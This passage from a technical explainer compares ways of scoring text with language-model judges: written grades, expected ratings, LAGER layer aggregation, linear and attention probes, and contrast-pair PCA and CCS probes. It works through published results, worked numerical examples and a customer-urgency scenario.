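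Their method, LAGER, uses all the layers. A model normally multiplies its last hidden state by an output matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token. LAGER applies the same matrix to the hidden state of every layer, at the position where the grade is due. This gives one logit per rating and layer, and LAGER combines them in three steps:

1. For each rating s, it computes a weighted sum over the layers, z(s) = Σ w_l · z_l(s), where w_l is the weight of layer l.
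2. It converts the sums into probabilities, P(s) = e^z(s) / Σ e^z(s′), where the sum covers all the ratings s′.
3. It computes the expected rating from those probabilities.

The simplest version gives every layer the same weight and needs no labels. The tuned version learns one weight per layer from 1,000 human-graded examples and leaves the model unchanged. A 32-layer model needs 33 weights, because the input to the first layer also gets one. A linear probe would instead learn a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

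Lai and colleagues tested LAGER on three sets of chatbot answers that people had graded from 1 to 5. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human grades, averaged over the three sets and over prompts with and without reasoning.

| Model | Written grade | Expected rating | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
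| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

The tuned version was best for every model, but for four of the six, equal weights came within 0.003 of it. For InternLM3-8B, equal weights did worse than the ordinary expected rating. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, using the expected rating lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.519 to 0.495, although it raised the Pearson correlation slightly, from 0.541 to 0.546. The Spearman drop may occur because a very confident model gives the other grades so little probability that the differences in expected rating between texts with the same written grade are mostly noise.

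The tuned version's results depend heavily on how it chooses the final rating and when it converts logits into probabilities. With InternLM3-8B on one of the three sets, it reached 0.545. Returning the most probable rating instead of the average lowered this to 0.373. Converting each layer's logits into probabilities before combining them lowered it to 0.452, because early conversion loses information about how strongly each layer favours a rating.

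LAGER's advantage over expected ratings nearly disappeared on a different task. Lai and colleagues had three models rate the strength of emotions in dialogues from 1 to 9, and tuned LAGER used the layer weights learned on the chatbot answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, written grades gave a correlation of 0.478, expected ratings 0.652 and tuned LAGER 0.657. A company that can read only the final probabilities would have got almost all of the improvement over written grades.

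*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) trains a correction that uses the judge's hidden states and rating logits to move the judge's distribution of ratings towards the human one. Unlike LAGER with equal weights, it needs human ratings. Both methods need an open model, because providers of closed models don't give users the hidden states.

### When the probabilities are missing or misleading

Some providers don't return probabilities, but a company can still run the same prompt many times with random sampling and average the written grades. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) did this with 20 runs per text. For the two messages at the start of this section, an average of 20 runs would have a standard error of about 0.13 points, small enough to put them in the right order almost every time. But this method takes 20 runs instead of one, and a grade with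 a probability of 1% would be missing from 82% of such batches.

Other providers return only the most probable tokens. When Licht and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o, at least one of the nine ratings was missing from the 20 tokens returned for more than 90% of the texts. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) faced the same limit with Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave each missing rating a probability of 0.00001. This substitution usually has little effect on the expected rating, because a missing token can't be more probable than any token on the list.

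A more serious problem arises when the model doesn't begin its answer with a rating. If it gives "The" a probability of 0.90, "4" 0.02 and "3" 0.01, the formula still returns a normal-looking 3.67, based on only 3% of the distribution. This problem can be detected by checking whether the ratings' total probability is low before renormalising, and the depression study used that total to check whether its models were following the answer format. With an open model, the software can write "Rating:" itself, so that the rating has to come next. If the model explains itself first, the software must find the right number in its answer, since "Step 2" also contains a digit. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used the first rating after the word "Score:", which worked for at least 95% of outputs from two of its judges.

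Even complete probabilities may add little if the model is too confident. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT used a research article's title to grade it from 1 to 4. It gave "3" a probability of 99.7%, so the expected rating was 2.997. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's expected ratings still clustered around 0.0, 0.9 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without examples in the prompt, Llama ranked the advertisements almost as well as Qwen2.5-72B (0.89 against 0.91), but its typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13).

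Yes-probabilities can crowd together near 0 and 1 in the same way. The yes-probability equals 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Messages with d = 4, 6 and 8 get 0.982, 0.998 and 1.000 after rounding to three decimals. The company can store d instead, which keeps the messages in the same order and spreads out the values near the ends. To find out whether a message with d = 8 is really more urgent than one with d = 6, the company would have to compare the scores with human ratings.

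## The case for a linear probe on hidden states

Written grades and output probabilities come from the end of the model's computation, but Lai and colleagues found that ratings from earlier layers often agree better with human ratings. Linear probes use the model's hidden states instead of its output. Their supporters argue that a model represents a judgement such as "this message is urgent" as a direction in those states, and that a few labelled examples are enough to find it.

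The probe's weights w define this direction, and its score depends on how far the hidden state h lies along it:

Score = w · h + b

Three numbers are enough for an example. Suppose a trained probe has the weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) and the constant b = −0.1:

| Message | Hidden state | Score | After the logistic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of my colleagues cannot log in | (1.0, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.65 |
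| Our shop is down and nobody can pay | (1.5, 0.2, 0.5) | 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.75 |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. If the company trained the probe on yes-or-no labels, 0.75 is the estimated probability that a person would call the message urgent. It doesn't measure how urgent the message is, because a message that everyone considers slightly urgent could get 0.99. If the company has human urgency grades from 1 to 5, it can train the probe to predict the grade instead.

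### How many labels a probe needs

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes on 500 labelled pairs of chatbot answers to predict which answer was better. They compared a probe on Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, with the same model used as a prompted judge and with a version fine-tuned on the same 500 pairs. The table shows the percentage of labels each method matched in three datasets, where guessing would match 50%.

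| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, prompted judge | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, linear probe | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 56.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B, prompted judge | 47.2 | 89.9 | 71.2 |

The small model did no better than chance as a judge, but a linear probe on its hidden states beat chance on every dataset. The probe's result on HH-RLHF is better than it looks, because human annotators agree on only about 63% of those pairs. But the 14-billion-parameter judge beat the probe on the other two datasets, so a company that can run a larger model may not need a probe on a small one.

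A model could have seen the labels during its training. To test this, Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar appeared. The probe still reached 78.3% on Nectar.

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, measured how quickly probes learn from labelled examples. They used four models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and sentences from company reports and news articles, labelled for environmental, social or governance content. The probe was at least as accurate as the model's own yes-or-no answer in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and topic with 100 labels, and in 11 with 250.

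### Training a probe step by step

Suppose a company's employees have labelled 500 customer messages as urgent or not urgent. The company sets some aside for a final test and trains the probe on the rest.

1. It chooses the prompt. The model can read the bare message, or the message together with a definition of urgency and a question. Across seven such wordings, Hazenoot and colleagues found that the accuracy of a probe on the last token varied by 3 to 5 percentage points. A model reads from left to right, so a question that comes after the message can't affect the hidden states of the message's own tokens.
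2. It chooses which tokens to use. It can take the last token's hidden state, or pool the hidden states of all the tokens by taking the mean or the maximum of each number. The mean should cover only the text the company wants to score. When Galatolo and Beloucif included the tokens of the user's question in the average, the hidden states of better and worse answers no longer formed distinguishable groups.
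3. It chooses a layer by cross-validation. The company divides its training messages into five parts, trains a probe for each layer on four parts and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has served as the test once, and keeps the layer with the best average.
4. It standardises the hidden states by subtracting each number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both must come from the training messages alone, because otherwise information about the test messages leaks into the probe.
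5. It fits the weights. For yes-or-no labels, the usual method is logistic regression, which makes the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible. For grades, ridge regression minimises Σ(y − w · h − b)² + α Σw², where y is the human grade. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Regularised logistic regression adds the same kind of penalty.
6. It tests the finished probe on the messages it set aside. If it reported the cross-validation result of the best layer instead, the figure would be too high, because some of that layer's lead would be luck.

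Step 4 matters because the scale of hidden-state values differs greatly between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance of a hidden-state value within each class of texts was about 0.01 for Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Gemma. Without standardising, a penalty that suits one model would be useless for the other.

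Step 5 needs the penalty because a hidden state has more numbers than the company has messages. Many sets of weights would therefore fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone had shuffled the labels, and most of those sets would fail on new messages.

A good set of weights takes into account how much each number varies within a class, as well as how far apart the class averages are. Suppose urgent messages average 1 higher than other messages on two numbers, which are independent and normally distributed within each class. The first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, perhaps because it also reflects the message's length. The simplest direction is the difference between the class averages, which gives both numbers the same weight. Fisher's discriminant also divides each difference by the variance, so the weights become 1 and 0.25. This raises the AUC from 0.74 to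 0.79.

The company can't estimate the variances and correlations reliably from a few hundred messages when each hidden state has thousands of numbers. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use the direction w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, and I is the identity matrix. A larger λ moves w back towards the direction of Δμ. The penalty in ridge regression has much the same effect.

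The choice of layer usually has little effect on a probe's performance. Sadeghi and Becker fixed it in advance at 44% of the model's depth, and for each of their three models the average AUC was within 0.004 of the best of ten layers. Galatolo and Beloucif recommend starting from the middle of the model. Hazenoot and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by training a ridge classifier on nearly every layer and a logistic regression on the resulting scores.

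The best pooling method is less predictable. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better than the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. Hazenoot and colleagues found that the last token worked best for environmental content, but the maximum worked best for social and governance content. Trying every pooling method takes little extra compute, because the company can save the hidden states once and reuse them.

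### Learning which tokens matter

Averaging token scores can hide a decisive sentence. A customer might praise the new logo, ask about a font and then mention that nobody can pay. If the three sentences are equally long and their tokens score −1, −1 and 3 respectively, the mean is only 0.33.

An attention probe learns a second set of weights, q, that determines how much each token counts. Its score is Σ a_j (v · h_j), where h_j is the hidden state of token j, v holds the ordinary probe weights, and a_j = e^(q · h_j) / Σ e^(q · h_k), summed over all tokens k. If q · h is 0 for the first two sentences and 2 for the third, the third gets 79% of the weight and the score rises to 2.15. A probe can also add up the results of several of these units, called heads.

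The research group EleutherAI compared mean, last-token and attention probes on two small Gemma models. On one collection of text classification datasets, the mean probe did better than the last-token probe. An attention probe with eight heads mostly did better than the mean probe, while one with a single head had mixed results. On a second collection, the last-token probe did better than the mean probe, and attention gave no clear improvement over the last-token probe.

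An attention probe has more to learn, so it needs more examples of the concept. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did consistently worse than mean-pooled linear probes when the training data was unbalanced. The paper suggests that when positive examples are rare, the probe doesn't learn enough about which tokens to use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so they replaced each head's weighted average with the score of its highest-scoring token.

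An attention probe is therefore most promising when averaging the hidden states over all tokens already works better than using only the last token's, and the company has many examples of urgent messages. For short customer messages, the simpler probes are a sensible start.

### Contrast pairs

A probe on single messages has to separate urgency from everything else that varies between them, such as topic and length. Contrast pairs remove much of this variation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced them for questions with two possible answers. The method runs the model on the same prompt twice, with a different answer at the end each time, and subtracts one last-token hidden state from the other.

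The company could show the model two messages and end the prompt with "The more urgent message is Choice 1" in one version and "Choice 2" in the other. Both versions contain the same messages, so subtracting one version's hidden state from the other's removes most of the information about topic and length. The remaining difference should mainly reflect the change of token from "1" to "2" and which answer is correct.

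Centring removes the first of these. The software subtracts the average hidden state of all the prompts ending in "1" from each of those prompts, and does the same for the prompts ending in "2". The effect on the differences is the same as subtracting their average, which is (5.0, 0.0) in this example with two numbers:

| More urgent message | Difference | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | (5.1, 1.0) | (0.1, 1.0) |
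| Choice 2 | (4.9, −1.2) | (−0.1, −1.2) |
| Choice 1 | (5.0, 0.9) | (0.0, 0.9) |
| Choice 2 | (5.0, −0.7) | (0.0, −0.7) |

The first number is large before centring but doesn't measure urgency. Centring leaves the second number dominant, and its sign shows which message is more urgent. If the company has labels, it can fit a logistic regression to the centred differences.

The company can also use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction without labels. PCA finds the direction along which the data varies most, called the first principal component. In the example, this is almost exactly the second number, and the company can use it as an unsupervised probe. PCA can't determine which end of the direction means "Choice 1", so the company still needs a few labels to set the sign.

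Centring works best when each answer is right about half the time. If Choice 1 were always the more urgent message, the average difference would contain the urgency signal, and centring would remove it. The company can balance the answers for pairs of messages by shuffling their order, but it can't balance yes-or-no questions about single messages without knowing which ones are urgent.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of imbalance with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on a separate labelled dataset exceeded an AUC of 0.75. On maths solutions, the unsupervised probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, but no worse when trained only on incorrect ones.

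### The strongest direction may be the wrong one

PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which in a set of messages may reflect something other than urgency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this with movie reviews in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They asked whether each review was positive or negative and added "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them, and the PCA probe sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

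A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and became similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that contrast-consistent search (CCS), an alternative to PCA from the 2022 work, has no built-in preference for the right feature. CCS trains a probe to give probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two opposite answers. For each pair, it tries to minimise

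[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. But a probe can make both terms zero for every message by detecting any yes-or-no property of the message, such as whether it contains capital letters, and returning p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent.

"Banana" can mislead a contrast pair even though the word appears in both prompts and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that a model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Such a combination occurs in only one of the two prompts, so neither subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's nor centring over the whole dataset removes it.

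Their remedy is to group similar pairs automatically and centre and rescale each group separately. They form the groups from the average of each pair's two hidden states, which contains both answers and so shouldn't reveal which one is right. On reviews with random words, this raised the accuracy of a PCA probe on Mistral-7B from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels.

The remedy doesn't work reliably. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of maths solutions and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one solution, chosen at random. Grouping the pairs did not noticeably help the unsupervised probes. In another test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods they tried, including prompting, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

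Unsupervised methods also can't find a concept that exists only in the user's mind. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. A model told only to pick the better poem can't discover this rule. A company with its own definition of urgency has the same problem unless it puts the definition in the prompt or provides labels.

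Labels are the most dependable answer to this objection. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, including those with distractions. Even a company that wants to use an unsupervised probe should label enough messages to check whether the direction tracks urgency or a surface cue such as capital letters. A supervised probe will still use such cues, however, if they predict the label.

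### Probes against judges on eight datasets

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of contrast-pair probes with prompted judges. It covers 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families.

Maiya and colleagues used six main datasets. NEWSROOM and SummEval contain news summaries, and HANNA contains short stories. People had graded these texts for qualities such as coherence, fluency and surprise, and the researchers converted the grades into pairwise comparisons. The other three datasets test common sense. The task in ROCStories is to choose the ending that fits a story, in MCTACO to choose the more sensible answer about a passage, and in CaTeRS to choose which of two events came first.

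For each pair, the prompt presented both texts, asked a question such as which summary was more coherent, and ended with "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". The probes used the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's final token. Maiya and colleagues compared the probes with pairwise judging, averaged over both orders of the texts. On the three text-quality datasets, they also compared them with written grades from 1 to 5 and with *G-Eval*'s expected ratings.

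The unsupervised probes agreed with the human labels better than the prompted methods did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a model family, a probe on a small model almost always beat prompting much larger models. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8 against the majority vote of a human panel and again did better than prompting. A probe needs two passes through the model per comparison, the same as a prompted judge run on both orders of the pair.

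Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did even better, and the gain over unsupervised probes was larger for text quality than for common sense. Maiya and colleagues suggest that text quality is more subjective, so labels help the probe match the raters' standards. Most companies would want to collect far fewer than 5,000 labels, and these results don't show that a few are enough.

The supervised probes also beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples at all three sizes, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On text quality, the fine-tuned models did worse than even the unsupervised probes. But fine-tuning used only one pass through the examples, so other settings might have worked better, and Maiya and colleagues expect it to overtake probes when labels are plentiful. Galatolo and Beloucif's results, in which fine-tuning beat probes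 on one of three datasets, suggest that neither method is consistently better.

The study then tested whether probes on Llama 3.1 70B still worked on a dataset they had not been trained on. The table shows F1 scores. The middle columns cover the supervised probes, by training dataset. The last column covers all the unsupervised probes, whose results hardly depended on which dataset they were trained on.

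| Tested on | NEWSROOM | SummEval | HANNA | ROCStories | MCTACO | CaTeRS | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | – | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | 0.66 | – | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | 0.67 | 0.62 | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70–0.71 |
| ROCStories | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 | – | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.96 | – | 0.74 | 0.95 |
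| CaTeRS | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.78 |

The supervised probes averaged 0.73 and the unsupervised ones 0.83. The unsupervised probe did better in 22 of the 30 combinations, and the supervised probe led by only 0.01 where it was ahead. The exceptions were supervised probes trained on ROCStories or MCTACO, which transferred about as well as unsupervised ones. The model's own judgement is almost always right on those two tasks, so the probe probably learned that judgement from the labels rather than the tastes of particular raters.

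The unsupervised probes transfer well because most of them point in nearly the same direction. Maiya and colleagues believe this direction reflects whether the model considers the appended answer correct, whatever the question. On this view, the prompt defines the concept, such as coherence or the order of events. The transfer also partly answers the objection that PCA may find any prominent feature, because a surface cue specific to one dataset would not have worked on the other five. It doesn't show what would happen if every dataset contained the same distraction, such as a professor's opinion.

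Maiya and colleagues also used LLMBar, a dataset of answers to instructions in which some subsets contain wrong answers designed to fool a judge. They trained probes only on the ordinary subsets. Both the probes and the prompted judge did worse on the deceptive subsets, but for Llama 3.1 70B the probes' performance dropped less on all but one of them. Four smaller models showed broadly the same pattern.

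The best layer differed between the two kinds of probe. On MT-Bench, supervised probes improved gradually and levelled off about 40 to 50% of the way through the model. Unsupervised probes jumped from an F1 of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 in the first half, and within a family the jump came earlier in larger models. A supervised probe can use a feature from the first layer where it exists, but PCA finds it only once it is the most prominent feature.

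### Whether the probe finds the model's own judgement

A probe can be accurate without finding the information that the model uses to answer. Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer and had five models judge MT-Bench again. F1 changed by −0.01 to +0.03, whereas it should have dropped a lot if the verdicts depended on that direction.

One explanation is that other directions carry the same information. Another is that the probe reads the hidden state after the answer "1" or "2" is already in the prompt, while a judge has to choose the answer one token earlier. The probe may therefore detect whether a given answer looks right, which could be easier than producing it. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness and sentiment. When they added directions to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour, the direction that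 detected a concept best was generally not the one that changed behaviour most.

A company that only wants accurate scores can use a probe even if its direction doesn't control the model's answers. But the company has to test the probe on messages that lack the usual cues, because the probe may not capture urgency as the model represents it.

Maiya and colleagues' probes all choose between two texts, and the researchers leave probes for direct grades to future work. The company could still build a scale from the comparisons. A supervised probe's score for a centred difference is the log-odds that the first message is more urgent, and the Bradley–Terry model treats those log-odds as the difference between the two messages' positions on the scale. However, an F1 score only measures how well the probe picks the more urgent message, so the company would need human grades to check the distances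 on that scale.

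## How steady and how finely graded the scores are

Written grades may be unstable and coarse. The same message might get a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next, and hundreds of different messages might all get a 4. Supporters of internal scores blame both problems on making the model write a single whole number. Defenders of written grades can reply that a better setup removes much of the instability, and that extra decimal places don't help if they are noise.

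### Running the same judge again

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested both problems in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, using 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Twelve open judges, three of them specialised judging models, graded each answer ten times. For the steadiest judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Selene-1 70B, 70 to 80% of grades matched the judge's most frequent grade for that answer. For Prometheus-2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only 40 to 50% did.

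These figures depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. Suppose a judge assigns the grades 4, 3, 5 and 2 probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At the study's temperature of 0.7, the software raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results, so the judge gives a 4 in 59% of runs. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the judge gives a 4 every time, and its grades don't reflect the combined probability of 0.50 that it still assigns to the other three.

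The study's prompts also told the judge to write feedback before its grade, and different feedback can lead to a different grade. Other setups give much steadier results. Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B, for example, almost always gave the same grade again.

Even at a temperature of 0, a language-model judge may not give the same verdict every time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the pair's majority verdict. Most of this inconsistency came from a few tasks. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency, but some remained, possibly because of rounding and the way the provider batches requests. The study also shuffled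 the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the changes may reflect position bias.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict makes the result steadier. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority from 50 runs. The pairs were deliberately close, so a company comparing an outage with a feature request would probably need fewer runs.

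If the model doesn't write an explanation first, expected ratings, yes-probabilities and trained probes involve no random choice of tokens, so they return the same score for the same input apart from small rounding differences. A written grade at temperature 0 is nearly as repeatable, so repeatability alone is a weak reason to switch to internal scores. A better reason is that internal scores can distinguish between texts that get the same written grade.

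### Ties and how to count them

The judges in the study by Girrbach and colleagues mostly used the top of the 1-to-10 scale. Preferred answers often got more than 8, and Qwen2.5-72B and Selene-1 70B gave even the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most answers look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

This leads to many ties. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher grade, and lenient agreement also counts ties as correct. For Llama-70B on the 5-point scale, strict agreement was 50.1% and lenient agreement was 92.6%, so 42.5% of the pairs were ties. The table shows this breakdown for two judges, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference.

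| Judge and scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama-70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale is useful only if the judge can tell the texts apart. The longer scale reduced ties for both judges, but only Llama gained from it. Its share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 11.1 points and its share of wrongly ordered pairs by 4.3. For InternLM, the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, no better than breaking the ties at random.

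Researchers often break ties at random, which makes a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge orders 40% of pairs correctly and 10% wrongly, and gives equal grades in the other 50%. Random choices get half of the ties right, so the reported accuracy is 40 + 25 = 65%. A company that also broke ties at random would get 65%, but 25 of those points would come from luck. Random tie-breaking raises Llama-70B's accuracy on the 5-point scale from 50.1% to 71.4%.

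### Four scores from the same judges

Girrbach and colleagues then compared written grades with all three kinds of internal score. Written grades ran from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random, and expected ratings ran from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the probes on the hidden state at the point where the model would begin its answer, with preferred answers labelled "good" and rejected answers "bad". They did this for only three models because extracting hidden states took a lot of computation.

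The first table shows average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs.

| Judge | Written grade | Expected rating | Yes-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | – |
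| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The second shows the average Pearson correlation with ratings that people or GPT-4 gave to single answers.

| Judge | Written grade | Expected rating | Yes-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
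| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.52 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 | – |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.36 | – | 0.03 | 0.40 |

For Phi-4, Llama and Selene, expected ratings ordered 4 to 6 percentage points more pairs correctly than written grades did, but the two correlated about equally well with single ratings. Avoiding ties helps most when the task is to choose between answers, and less when the reference comes from a 5-point scale, as it did in the second table.

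Avoiding ties also helped when the judges ranked many answers. The researchers collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each method's ranking with one by GPT-5 mini. Llama-3.3-70B's Spearman correlation rose from 0.30 with written grades to 0.45 with expected ratings, and Selene's rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Phi-4's was 0.38 with written grades, 0.42 with expected ratings and 0.43 with a probe.

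Expected ratings did badly for all three Qwen models. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated output probabilities and present probes as a remedy. On pairs, the probe on Qwen3-14B reached 0.78 and the expected rating reached 0.64. But the model's probability of answering "yes" also reached 0.78 without any labels, so asking a different question was enough to get the information out of the model.

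The cause may be the problem with two-digit scores rather than calibration. Qwen models split "10" into two tokens, while Llama and Phi-4 use one, so the formula would count a 10 from Qwen as a 1. The study didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the −0.15 correlation of Qwen3-14B's expected ratings in the ranking test. A company that uses a Qwen model should try a scale from 1 to 9 before concluding that it needs a probe.

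The case for probes is stronger with Prometheus, a model trained to grade in one particular format. It didn't follow the prompts for expected ratings or yes-probabilities, so neither score was usable, but a probe on its hidden states beat its written grades in both tables.

The prompts may have put written grades at a disadvantage. Judges had to write feedback before giving a written grade, whereas the prompts for expected ratings called for only a number. Wang and colleagues found that judges often grade better without writing an explanation. The published 10-point prompt also describes ten grades but then calls for a number from 1 to 5, which may have led some judges to mix up the two scales if the researchers used the prompt as published.

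### Why good-or-bad labels give poor grades

Phi-4's probe matched the model's expected ratings on pairs but did much worse on single ratings, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.59 for the expected ratings. Girrbach and colleagues think the likely reason is the training objective, binary cross-entropy, which is also used in logistic regression. For a text labelled "good", the loss is log(1 + e^−s), where s is the probe's raw score. Raising s from −2 to 1 reduces the loss by 1.81, but raising it from 4 to 7 reduces it by only 0.02. Once the probe clearly classifies both a good answer and an excellent one as "good", scoring the excellent one higher barely reduces the loss, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

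The logistic function then compresses the scores further. Suppose five messages with human grades from 1 to 5 have raw scores of −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The logistic function turns these into 0.12, 0.73, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00, and their Pearson correlation with the grades falls from 1 to 0.85. The company can avoid this second effect by keeping the raw scores. To fix the first, it needs to train a probe on labels that show degrees of urgency.

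Good-or-bad labels are easy to get, however. Girrbach and colleagues trained a second set of probes by treating every answer from a strong model as good and every answer from a weak one as bad. On pairs, these probes came within 0.01 of the ones trained on preference labels. In the ranking test, they did worse for Phi-4 (0.33 against 0.43) and Qwen3-14B (0.37 against 0.46), perhaps because the test prompts came from the same collection as the preference labels.

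### Changing the answer format

If a judge's assessment of a text didn't depend on the scale, switching from a 5-point to a 100-point scale would only change the units. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with six judges and 5,497 items. Each judge graded every item from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and could use fractions. After the researchers converted the grades to a common range, each judge's grades were largely consistent across scales for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices. They were much less consistent for the quality of summaries and chatbot answers, especially among the weaker judges.

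Twelve people also graded 150 of the items on all three scales. Judges and people agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale, although the best scale differed between datasets. This is compatible with the finding that a 10-point scale produces fewer ties than a 5-point one, because Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how well the judges' grades matched people's. A judge can match people well on average and still give similar texts the same grade.

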